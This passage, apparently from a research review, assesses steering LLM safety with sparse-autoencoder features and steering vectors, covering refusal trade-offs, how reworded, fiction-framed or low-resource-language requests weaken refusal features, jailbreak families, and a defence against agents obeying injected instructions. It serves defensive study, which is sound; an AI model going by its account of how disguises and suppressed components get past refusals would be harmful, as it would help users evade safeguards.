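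The evidence that steering a feature can improve both safety and usefulness is weak. As printed, the safety gain occurred at a strength of −2 and the usefulness gain at a strength of 4, so the two figures don't describe the same setting. Both gains are relative to the unsteered model's score, which is set at 100. If the unsteered model had refused 50% of harmful prompts, for example, a gain of 18.9% would mean refusing about 59%. The selection procedure can't have run exactly as described, because the stated cut-off score of 1.7 is higher than the formula's maximum of 1.5. The other two reported features showed the usual trade-off. Feature 9000 improved safety by 8.8% and reduced usefulness by 16.3%, and feature 43692 improved safety by about 10% and reduced usefulness by about 26%.

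Bas and Novak (2025) give another, more general reason to doubt selection by activity. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, they built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to deception and punctuation habits. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the resulting vector steered. The study used steering vectors rather than SAE features, and aimed to bring out behaviours rather than suppress them, but its result still suggests that a large difference between harmful and harmless prompts is a poor guide to which feature will work.

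In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) favour selecting features by their effect on the model's output. O'Brien and colleagues already chose features by their effect, and their experience suggests that the choice must also account for effects on harmless prompts.

### Weak, moderate and excessive strengths

The trade-off was milder in Llama 3.1 8B, the second model that O'Brien and colleagues steered. Clamping feature 28305 to 1.5 raised refusals from 59.8% to 72.8% on harmful WildGuard prompts and from 3.1% to 6.9% on harmless ones. MMLU accuracy fell by about 2 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. But the useful range was narrow. GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.6% at a clamp of 2 to 60.7% at 2.5 and 7.1% at 3. Refusals on harmful prompts rose only from 76.5% to 82.2% over the same range, so an operator who watched only the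 refusal rate would miss the loss of arithmetic ability.

The refusal rate can also fall if the switch is too strong. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar single-refusal method to find one feature each in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. As they added the feature's direction to the activations at increasing strengths, refusals on harmful prompts rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero. They counted refusals by matching phrases, so the fall could mean that the models gave harmful answers or that their text was too garbled to contain a refusal. Steering with a random feature also brought refusals close to zero, which suggests that strong steering in any direction can disrupt a refusal.

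Bas and Novak found the same rise and fall for most of their behaviours. As strength increased, the replies steadily became less coherent and less relevant to the question, even while the behaviour was still becoming more pronounced. Choosing the strength with the greatest effect therefore means accepting somewhat worse replies.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose we add a vector of length α to an activation of length L, at right angles to it. The new activation has length √(L² + α²). Most current models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer reads them, which shrinks the original content by this factor:

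L / √(L² + α²)

The shrinkage factor is 0.89 when α is half of L, 0.71 when they are equal, and 0.32 when α is three times L. The later layers then receive a strong signal to refuse and a weak version of everything else, including the question. Writing a coherent refusal requires some of that weakened information, so a very strong push can prevent even refusals. O'Brien and colleagues didn't identify what caused the losses they reported, and shrinkage may be only part of the cause.

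He and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more strongly to steering, because Qwen3-4B reached higher refusal rates than Qwen3-1.7B. However, Qwen3-4B also refused more before steering. On WildGuard, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 14 points in both models, and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 26 points in the larger model and 14 in the smaller. Two models from one family, both small by current standards, are weak evidence of how the trade-off changes with size.

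### More refusals or better judgement?

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising harm, or because it has become readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2. If it became more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt without getting better at recognizing harm, it might refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones, and d′ would still be about 2. Better recognition of harm would raise d′. The measure assumes that the model's tendency to refuse follows bell curves of equal width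 for the two kinds of prompt, so small differences in d′ mean little. The table shows d′ calculated from the published WildGuard rates.

| Model and setting | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini, feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 1.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 1.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 1.7 |
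| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature 28305 at 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, unsteered | 40.5% | 4.4% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, steered | 54.9% | 30.7% | 0.6 |

None of these switches made a model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The best result was in Llama, where the switch made the model more likely to refuse without weakening that ability. Phi-3 Mini at clamp 12 and Qwen3-4B also became more likely to refuse, but they got clearly worse at telling the two apart.

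O'Brien and colleagues separated harmful from harmless prompts better by adding a classifier that turned on the switch only for prompts it classified as unsafe. With feature 22373 set to 12, Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of harmful and 9.1% of harmless WildGuard prompts (d′ = 2.4), and its MMLU accuracy was 66.2%. The improvement comes from the classifier, which the WildGuard researchers had trained for this kind of task, so it may do less well on other prompts.

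A feature can also separate harmful from harmless prompts well on one test but poorly on another. In Llama, clamping another feature, 22992, to 8 produced refusals on 87.7% of harmful and only 0.1% of harmless WildGuard prompts, by far the best result in the study. At the same setting, the model refused half of XSTest's harmless prompts and scored 0.0% on TruthfulQA and 0.2% on GSM8K. A pass on a standard safety test shows that the feature can raise refusals at that strength on prompts like those in the test. In the experiments without a classifier, the model refused more because it had become more prone to refuse in general or had stopped working properly. There is no sign that it had become better at recognising harm.

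## What happens when a harmful request is reworded?

A switch that stops one wording of a harmful request may miss another. Some rewordings are plain paraphrases, in which a user happens to choose different words. Others are adversarial, meaning someone chose the wording to get past the model's safeguards.

Wording has a large effect on whether a model answers a harmful request, even without a safety switch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares three versions of 647 harmful requests, from indirect to blunt, on the unsteered model Gemma-4-31B. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form, and for 297 of these, two independent graders both found at least one harmful answer. Tests that use only blunt requests therefore evaluate a switch mostly on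 requests the model would refuse without it.

### How a change of wording can defeat a switch

A harm feature may respond to particular words more than to their meaning. For example, a feature labelled "drug manufacture" might activate mainly on certain drug names. If a request avoids those names, the feature stays at zero, so clamping it to zero changes nothing.

There is evidence that refusal depends partly on individual words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that models had wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Deleting a suspicious-sounding phrase from 57 other prompts reduced refusals by 4 to 50 points, but it also changed what the prompts asked for. Fewer refusals were an improvement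 here because the requests were harmless. But a harmful request can also be reworded to remove its alarming words, and a switch that relies on those words would then miss it.

A conditional switch can fail because a harmful request doesn't trigger it. In the usual design, as *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes it, the switch steers the model only if a similarity score for the prompt's activation exceeds a threshold. A reworded request that scores just below the threshold therefore isn't steered at all.

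The trigger in *ALTSTEER* (2026) fired on 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone, and on 89.5% when the same prompts followed a harmless exchange on a related topic. The share of misses rose by half, from 7.0% to 10.5%. Stronger steering can't stop the requests that the trigger misses, so the outcome depends on whether the model refuses on its own.

A switch that adds a fixed vector can fail because its strength is set too low. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation extends more than 5 units along a refusal direction. The table shows the results for three made-up requests at two strengths.

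| Request | Unsteered | Add 3 | Add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 3 | 6, refuses | 8, refuses |
| Reworded harmful | 1 | 4, answers | 6, refuses |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.5 | 3.5, answers | 5.5, refuses |

A strength of 3 stops the plain harmful request but not the reworded one. Raising the strength to 5 stops both, but the model then refuses the harmless request as well. Setting the component to 6 for every request, instead of adding to it, would make the model refuse all of them, harmful or not.

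How often this failure occurs depends on how far rewording moves an activation along the switch's direction. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) proposes that a paraphrase mainly moves an activation along "nuisance" directions, which are unrelated to its meaning. If n is that movement, the new component along the switch's direction v is

v·(h + n) = v·h + v·n

If v is perpendicular to n, then v·n is zero and the push works as well as before. However, a vector built from prompts in one style may partly represent the style itself. Changing the style could then lower the component even if the meaning stayed the same.

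### Harm features and refusal features

Rewording can also stop a model from refusing a request that it recognises as harmful. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied how recognising harm leads to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to the model's refusal direction. They then kept the 20 of these features with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply.

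Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues called these refusal features because turning them down made the models answer harmful requests in every category. They treated features found for only some categories as harm features. The grouping therefore depends on how many categories share a feature and what the feature does, not on its label.

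To test whether harm features drive refusal features, the researchers multiplied the harm features' values by −3 and measured the effect on the refusal features. They also measured how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with "I", as refusals usually do. For comparison, they did the same to a random set of 100 times as many features.

| Effect of the intervention | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
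|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features turned down | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, random features turned down | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of "I", harm features turned down | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of "I", random features turned down | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm features help cause refusal. A switch that lowers these features may therefore weaken the model's own refusal, which could make a harmful answer more likely if the model can still write one. The danger may be smaller for features that represent only a subject, such as chemistry, since Yeo and colleagues looked only at features close to the refusal direction.

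Yeo and colleagues then studied harmful requests rewritten to look harmless. Each model gave harmful answers to 70% of these. They used GPT-4o to make the harm explicit again, then compared feature activity on the two versions. The table shows how much lower the activity was on the disguised version.

| Result of the disguised request | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
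|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered | 73% lower | 49% lower | 40% lower | 10% lower |
| Model refused | 18% lower | 30% lower | 10% lower | 5% lower |

When rewording a harmful request got the model to comply, its refusal features lost much more activity than when the rewording failed. In Llama, the harm features were almost as active as they were for the explicit request, so the model apparently still represented the harm but did not refuse. In Gemma, the harm features also lost about half their activity, which would weaken any safety switch that relied on them.

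These comparisons cover less than half of the successful disguises, because Yeo and colleagues left out those whose explicit versions the model didn't refuse. Gemma refused only 38% of the explicit versions and Llama 42%. The comparisons also don't prove that lower activation of the refusal features caused the harmful answers. A stronger test would restore those features to their earlier values and check whether the model refused again. O'Brien and colleagues' results with clamping make that outcome plausible.

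Yeo and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a phrase framing an otherwise unchanged request as fiction or satire. The phrase lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, turning down the harm features had much less further effect after the phrase had lowered the refusal features. The phrase seems to have interrupted the process that the harm features normally drive.

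A trigger based on refusal features would probably miss many reworded harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on these features using plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested it on disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. The probe classified 85% of the disguised requests as harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama. The researchers counted these results as correct because they wanted to detect the loss of refusal, but a safety trigger with the same readings would not have fired on any of those requests.

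### Do features stay active under plain paraphrase?

A paraphrase can deactivate an SAE feature even when it barely changes the underlying activation. Many SAEs keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features active. The table shows an invented SAE that keeps the top two.

| Feature | Score on original | Score on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Harm | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Fiction | 2.8 | 3.1 |

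The harm feature's score falls by only 0.1, but its value falls from 3.0 to zero because the fiction feature takes its place. A switch that clamps the harm feature to zero then has no effect, although the activation extends almost as far along the harm direction as before.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of loss occurs. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of that text. The main experiments used SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the largest SAE, which had 12,288 features and kept up to 128 active, common features had an average sensitivity of 0.956. Rare features, which were active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, averaged only 0.585. On a larger collection of 1,712 pairs that was not used to develop the method, rare features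 averaged 0.467, meaning they dropped out more often than they stayed active.

The number of features allowed to be active mattered more than the size of the SAE. When Huang and colleagues raised this limit from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497, averaged over three SAE sizes. Reconstructions also became more accurate, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more stable features. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

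The average sensitivity of rare features differed widely between models. It was 0.647 in a large SAE for Gemma-2-9B and 0.929 in one for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Huang and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises an SAE when a paraphrase pushes an active feature below competing features. This raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on the larger collection, but made almost no difference in Gemma.

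A feature for a specific kind of harmful content is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so the results for rare features are more relevant here. But they are only a rough guide to safety switches, because the texts were general and Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text, whereas a switch acts on individual tokens. Some rare features may also represent a particular word or grammatical form. Such a feature can describe the model well and still be a poor safety switch, because it should stop activating when the wording changes.

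A feature with a clear label may still fail to activate on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took passages that activated each feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and had a language model write ten new texts with the same property. Of 1,347 features whose activity closely matched a verbal description, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written texts don't explain these failures, because in a blind check of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, people rated 79% as indistinguishable from the original passages, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages.

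Only about 6% of the well-described features therefore had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below. But Tian and colleagues had left out rare features and many that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. These filters removed about 8,000 of the 10,000 features they sampled, and a harm feature could easily be among them. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, so a larger SAE may have more specific harm features that respond less reliably.

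*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the whole set of active features before and after a paraphrase, using 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts, and SAEs for every layer of Gemma-3-27B. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. The index averaged 0.63 for English sentences and their paraphrases. If the two sets are the same size, about 77% of the features active on the original were also active on the paraphrase. With 15 active features, which is typical for these SAEs, three or four would not be active on the paraphrase.

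The feature sets overlapped less when the paraphrase was also in a different language. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Some features therefore seem to represent meaning across languages, but their labels can't be used to tell where they fail. Features with labels about content missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English.

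*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result for features chosen to represent personality traits. Researchers had a model paraphrase 500 pairs of texts for each of five traits, then repeated the feature selection. The chosen features still passed the selection thresholds, so they could still distinguish texts with a trait from texts without it. However, the openness feature was active on only 208 of the 500 texts expressing the trait, and the extraversion feature on 446. That is enough to identify a feature that tracks a trait on average, but a safety switch requires the feature to be active on every harmful request.

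Rewording matters most for switches that lower a harm feature or use a feature as a trigger, because a clamp that raises a refusal feature raises it however the request is worded.

### Refusal features under changes of grammar

Few published studies seem to test feature switches on plain paraphrases of harmful requests. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports a similar test that varied the grammatical form of requests. Without steering, the model refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. It also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, at 25% for commands and 30% for statements, which suggests that grammar affects refusal independently of content.

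The researchers found a refusal feature, number 3347, using only conditional sentences. When they amplified it, the model refused 100% of requests in every grammatical form. Steering unrelated to the feature's content made the model refuse an average of 18% of harmful requests not phrased as commands, so the result wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the model. Suppressing the feature produced harmful answers in only 8% of cases, presumably because the model could still refuse based on a request's meaning.

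This is encouraging for switches that raise refusal, since the feature worked on forms of request that weren't used to find it. But changing a command to a question can leave all the alarming words in place, so it is a milder test than a full paraphrase. Refusing 100% of harmful requests also doesn't establish that the model would still answer harmless ones with the switch at the same strength, as O'Brien and colleagues' results illustrate.

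### FaithSteer-BENCH

FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding and colleagues, is the broadest test of steering under changed prompts. It compares four ways of building a steering vector, none of which uses SAE features, so it provides only indirect evidence about feature-level switches. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences between paired examples of a behaviour and its opposite. PCA uses the direction along which those differences vary most, and TopPC does the same with activations from deeper layers. ITI trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of example and uses the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

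Ding and colleagues set one strength per method and model, then applied three pass-or-fail tests, which they call gates:

- **Control:** on plain prompts, the average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
- **Usefulness:** average accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most 0.02.
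- **Robustness:** under the worst of six changes, the model must retain at least 80% of its score on plain prompts.

Five of the changes alter the prompt by giving the model a role, telling it to take a fixed stance, changing the layout of the answer options, encoding the question, or translating it into Chinese. The sixth, which Ding and colleagues call "few-shot", keeps the prompt the same but builds the vector from fewer examples. The table shows the average probability of the target answer on the refusal questions for the two methods tested with all six changes.

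| Model and method | Plain, unsteered | Plain, steered | Role | Stance | Layout | Chinese | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
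| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Adding a role instruction or changing the layout sometimes weakened control and sometimes strengthened it. The role instruction raised the score in five of the eight settings and the new layout raised it in three, and the score fell in the rest. Most of these changes are small. The accuracies on this task are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests a test of 50 questions, so an accuracy near 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The larger gains in Llama-2-13B may come from the role instruction itself, which described the question as part of an evaluation by an AI governance body.

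The stance instruction lowered the score in six settings, sometimes by more than 0.10. It can conflict directly with the behaviour that the vector promotes, so it tests competing instructions more than rewording. Translation, which is closer to a paraphrase, lowered seven of the eight scores by between 0.04 and 0.10. Building the vector from a tenth of the examples left refusal scores at 98% to 104% of their original values.

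All eight settings failed the control gate. In six of them, the score rose by less than the required 0.15. The two Gemma settings rose by more than that but stayed below the required 0.70. Every setting would have failed even without the variation limit. The 0.15 requirement is demanding for models that already score fairly well. For example, Llama-2-13B would have had to rise from 0.67 to 0.82. Settings failed this gate because steering added too little on plain prompts by the benchmark's standard, not because rewording defeated it. All four CAA settings passed the usefulness gate, and all four ITI settings failed it. Only Gemma-7B with CAA passed the robustness gate.

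Average scores also hide how much a vector's effect varies between questions. Tan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in an early study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). FaithSteer-BENCH's results suggest that the variation can be large. CAA in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.12 on average, with a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the changes followed a bell curve, steering would have lowered that probability on about 30% of the questions.

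The benchmark's results on hallucination are less reliable than those on refusal. For Llama-2-7B on plain prompts, all 15 hallucination scores are identical to those for a different behaviour, which suggests a copying error. PCA's score also appears to jump from 0.36 to 0.68 when the researchers add the role instruction, which would make sense if the plain score belonged to another task. The large falls reported for this model on hallucination may therefore be partly an artefact.

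When the questions are encoded, all 16 scores for refusal and hallucination lie between 0.46 and 0.51, about the level of guessing. Ding and colleagues present encoding as the change that most consistently weakens steering, but losing the effect of steering would not by itself produce these scores. If the models could read the encoded questions and only the steering had failed, the refusal scores should have returned to about their unsteered values, which were 0.65 or 0.67 in the Llama models and 0.42 in Gemma. Instead, they moved towards 0.5 from above and below.

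The internal measurements also suggest that the vector still had an effect. In Llama-2-13B with ITI, the change that steering made to a later activation had an average length of 54.7 on plain prompts and 62.4 on encoded ones. Its direction also varied less between questions when they were encoded. Ding and colleagues conclude that a consistent internal effect doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't read the encoded questions. Without scores for unsteered models on those questions, the result is weak evidence that rewording defeats steering.

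## Do switches hold up on kinds of prompt they were not built on?

Some switches still work against attacks they were not built on, and a refusal vector built from English prompts works in most widely used languages. Protection is much weaker in languages where the model already seldom refuses, and researchers have hardly tested switches on new categories of harm. A switch that works on unfamiliar prompts may still fail against attackers who design their prompts to defeat it.

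### New families of attack

AlphaSteer learns from examples of known attacks when to push a model towards refusal. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using one family of attacks, then two, three and all six. The table shows how harmful the model's replies were, as a percentage, under each kind of attack. Bold figures mark the kinds included in training.

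| Families in training | Optimised strings | Evolved prompts | Altered templates | Model-written prompts (two methods) | Prompts with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | **8.8** | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5, 41.3 | 18.8 |
| Two | **8.1** | **1.9** | 24.4 | 37.5, 38.4 | 16.7 |
| Three | **8.4** | **1.5** | **4.2** | 35.7, 36.7 | 16.4 |
| Six | **8.2** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **7.8**, **7.2** | **6.8** |

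Adding a family of attacks to the training set protected the model against that family but did little against the others. For example, the score for evolved prompts fell from 35.8 to 1.9, but the scores for both model-written attacks stayed above 35 until the training included them. Chen and colleagues conclude that AlphaSteer mainly memorises corrections for attacks it has seen. The team had a competing method to promote, so an independent replication would be useful.

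The most favourable result for feature-level switches comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. Its method, CC-Delta, compares the model's activations on the same harmful request with and without an attack around it:

1. Run the model on the plain request and on an attack that contains it, and encode both sets of activations with an SAE.
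2. Average each feature over the tokens of the request itself, which appear in both prompts. Subtract the average inside the attack from the average on the plain request.
3. Discard features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the attack's format. Keep the features that shift consistently in one direction, and rank them by how large the typical shift is compared with its spread.
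4. While the model runs, shift the top-ranked features by their average difference Δ, multiplied by a strength α.

Written in the same way as a clamp, the last step is

h′ = D(z + αΔ) + e

Suppose a feature averages 6 on plain requests and 1 on the same requests inside an attack. Its Δ is 5, so at a strength of 1 the switch adds 5 to the feature. This moves the activation towards its state on the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

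In Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks had lowered all 25 top-ranked features, and 19 of them were never active in the attacked prompts used for selection. Clamping those 19 to zero would therefore have changed nothing on those prompts. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Attacks suppressed some heads, while others still carried a readable signal of harm. Disabling eight of the suppressible heads in Llama-3 raised attack success from 0% to over 95%. If different attacks suppress the same components, a switch that restores them could work against attacks it was not built on.

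Because the decoder is a weighted sum, CC-Delta adds the same vector at every token it steers:

v = α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …)

The researchers confirmed that computing this vector in advance gives almost identical activations and avoids running the SAE, which made the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. CC-Delta is therefore an ordinary steering vector in use, and the SAE only helps choose which parts of the difference to keep.

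### How well did CC-Delta transfer?

The researchers tested CC-Delta on four 2024 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They selected features using five "wrapper" attacks, which surround the request with other text, then tested the switch on a sixth wrapper and six attacks that rewrite the request. The original abstract lists twelve attacks and the ICML abstract lists thirteen, apparently because the ICML version includes an automated attack in which a second model revises the request for up to twenty rounds. Five of the six rewriting attacks are variants of one persuasion method, which limits the variety of the held-out attacks.

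The main comparison was with dense steering, which adds the average difference between the two sets of activations without using an SAE. On the held-out attacks, CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than dense steering in all four models. In Gemma-2-9B, however, dense steering had done better on the attacks used for selection.

The results for the automated attack show how much usefulness the model loses with this protection. The researchers measured usefulness as the average of fluency, MMLU accuracy and instruction-following. They reported safety at several limits on the loss of usefulness, which seem to apply to whichever of the three measures falls most. Each cell gives the safety score for CC-Delta, then for dense steering, and higher scores are safer.

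| Model | Unsteered | Loss up to 10 points | Loss up to 25 points | Loss up to 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 30%, 24% | 68%, 48% | 93%, 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 25%, 22% | 34%, 22% | 77%, 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 32%, 18% | 67%, 18% | 89%, 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 36%, 21% | 63%, 28% | 89%, 62% |

CC-Delta was safer than dense steering in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. But at the 10-point limit, its safety score never rose above 36%. Raising the score to 89% in Llama reduced average usefulness from 85% to 64%.

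The main side effect was a weaker ability to follow instructions. In the main experiments, which left out the automated attack, the 10-point setting raised safety by 7 to 17 points but lowered instruction-following by 7 to 9 points and MMLU accuracy by less than 3. The researchers also ran about 16,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. As they strengthened the switch, the model's tendency to answer these prompts declined more slowly than its ability to follow instructions.

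CC-Delta can only learn from attacks that contain the original request, because it needs the same tokens in both the request and the attack. It therefore can't use attacks that rewrite the request to find features, though the features it selected from other attacks still helped against them. It usually needs tens to hundreds of features, and the researchers suggest that earlier SAE switches performed poorly partly because they used only a handful.

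### New languages

A refusal vector built from English prompts transfers well to languages in which the model already refuses most harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages and added the English vector to each model's activations. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in three languages with little training text. The table shows how often the models failed to refuse.

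| Language | Model | Unsteered | English refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 languages, including English | Gemma-2-9B | 0.4–8% | 0% in most |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% |
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% |

In Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, the vector roughly halved the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, but that share was still more than a quarter in each language. These figures may overstate the danger because they include replies in which the model misunderstood the question.

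Building the vector from prompts in the weaker language doesn't appear to help. Ivanova tested this by removing each language's refusal direction and checking whether the model stopped refusing. Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests to nearly 100% in all four languages she tested. When she removed the Bashkir direction, the model still refused 94% of harmful requests in English and became no more compliant in Bashkir. If a model rarely refuses in a language, researchers presumably have too few clear refusals to find a direction.

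Even where the English vector works in other languages, it may cause more over-refusal there than in English. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more outside English. Ivanova measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, and found 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 in Bashkir. Adding a fixed vector moves both groups by the same amount, so it can't increase the separation between them. A vector strong enough to make the model refuse most harmful requests in Bashkir would probably also make it refuse many harmless ones, and compliance rates for harmful prompts don't measure this.

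Concept vectors unrelated to safety also seem to keep most of their direction across languages. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors from matched pairs of stories in five languages. The difference between the Mandarin vector and the average of the other four is 9% to 12% as long as the combined vector. A difference of that size could change the vector's direction by at most about 7 degrees. This fits the small losses that Ding and colleagues found when they translated their refusal questions into Chinese.

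*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the preprint of a 2026 paper in *Science*, describes steering the language a model writes in. The researchers trained a predictor for each concept, found the direction to which the predictor was most sensitive, and added that direction at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B then translated sentences into Mandarin, German or Spanish. The researchers also steered two concepts at once by adding their vectors, which suggests that a safety vector might work alongside a change of language. However, controlling the output language is a different task from suppressing harm in that language.

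All these experiments used steering vectors. The evidence for SAE features is less direct. Karne found that English sentences and their Russian paraphrases shared fewer than half of their active features, which suggests that a switch tied to one harm feature would transfer less well.

### New categories of harm

Researchers rarely build a switch from some categories of harm and then test it on the rest. Indirect evidence suggests that switches that raise refusal may work on new kinds of prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took their candidate features from a single refused request, yet the feature they chose raised refusals on a broad set of harmful prompts. Yeo and colleagues found refusal features shared by all seven of their harm categories.

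A switch that lowers a harm feature is less likely to transfer to new kinds of prompt, because it does nothing when that feature is inactive. An operator would need a reliable feature for each category of harm, including categories that nobody had anticipated.

### Long conversations and tool use

Switches also lose some of their effect in multi-turn conversations. ALTSTEER's trigger missed more harmful requests when a harmless exchange came first. The multi-turn attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tested still often succeeded with their switch at its strongest setting.

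The best evidence for steering in longer tasks concerns a different danger, indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the web pages or emails it reads. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) compared a model's activations when it followed such instructions and when it resisted them. He used the difference as a steering vector, which he subtracted from every token of text that the agent's tools returned, but not from the user's messages.

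Across five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, attack success on held-out tests fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The agents kept 93–100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks, though they lost more when they had to reason about the steered text.

This result is only partly relevant to harmful requests from users. CounterSteer can treat every instruction in the tools' output as suspect because the software marks where that output begins and ends. A user's message has no such boundary between harmful and harmless parts. The defence was also weaker when attackers altered the details the agent passed to a tool, such as an address, rather than its choice of tool. In these cases, Russinovich could read the model's decision from its activations only as it wrote the altered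 detail, too late for a switch that acts on the tools' output.

### Can SAE features detect harm in unfamiliar prompts?

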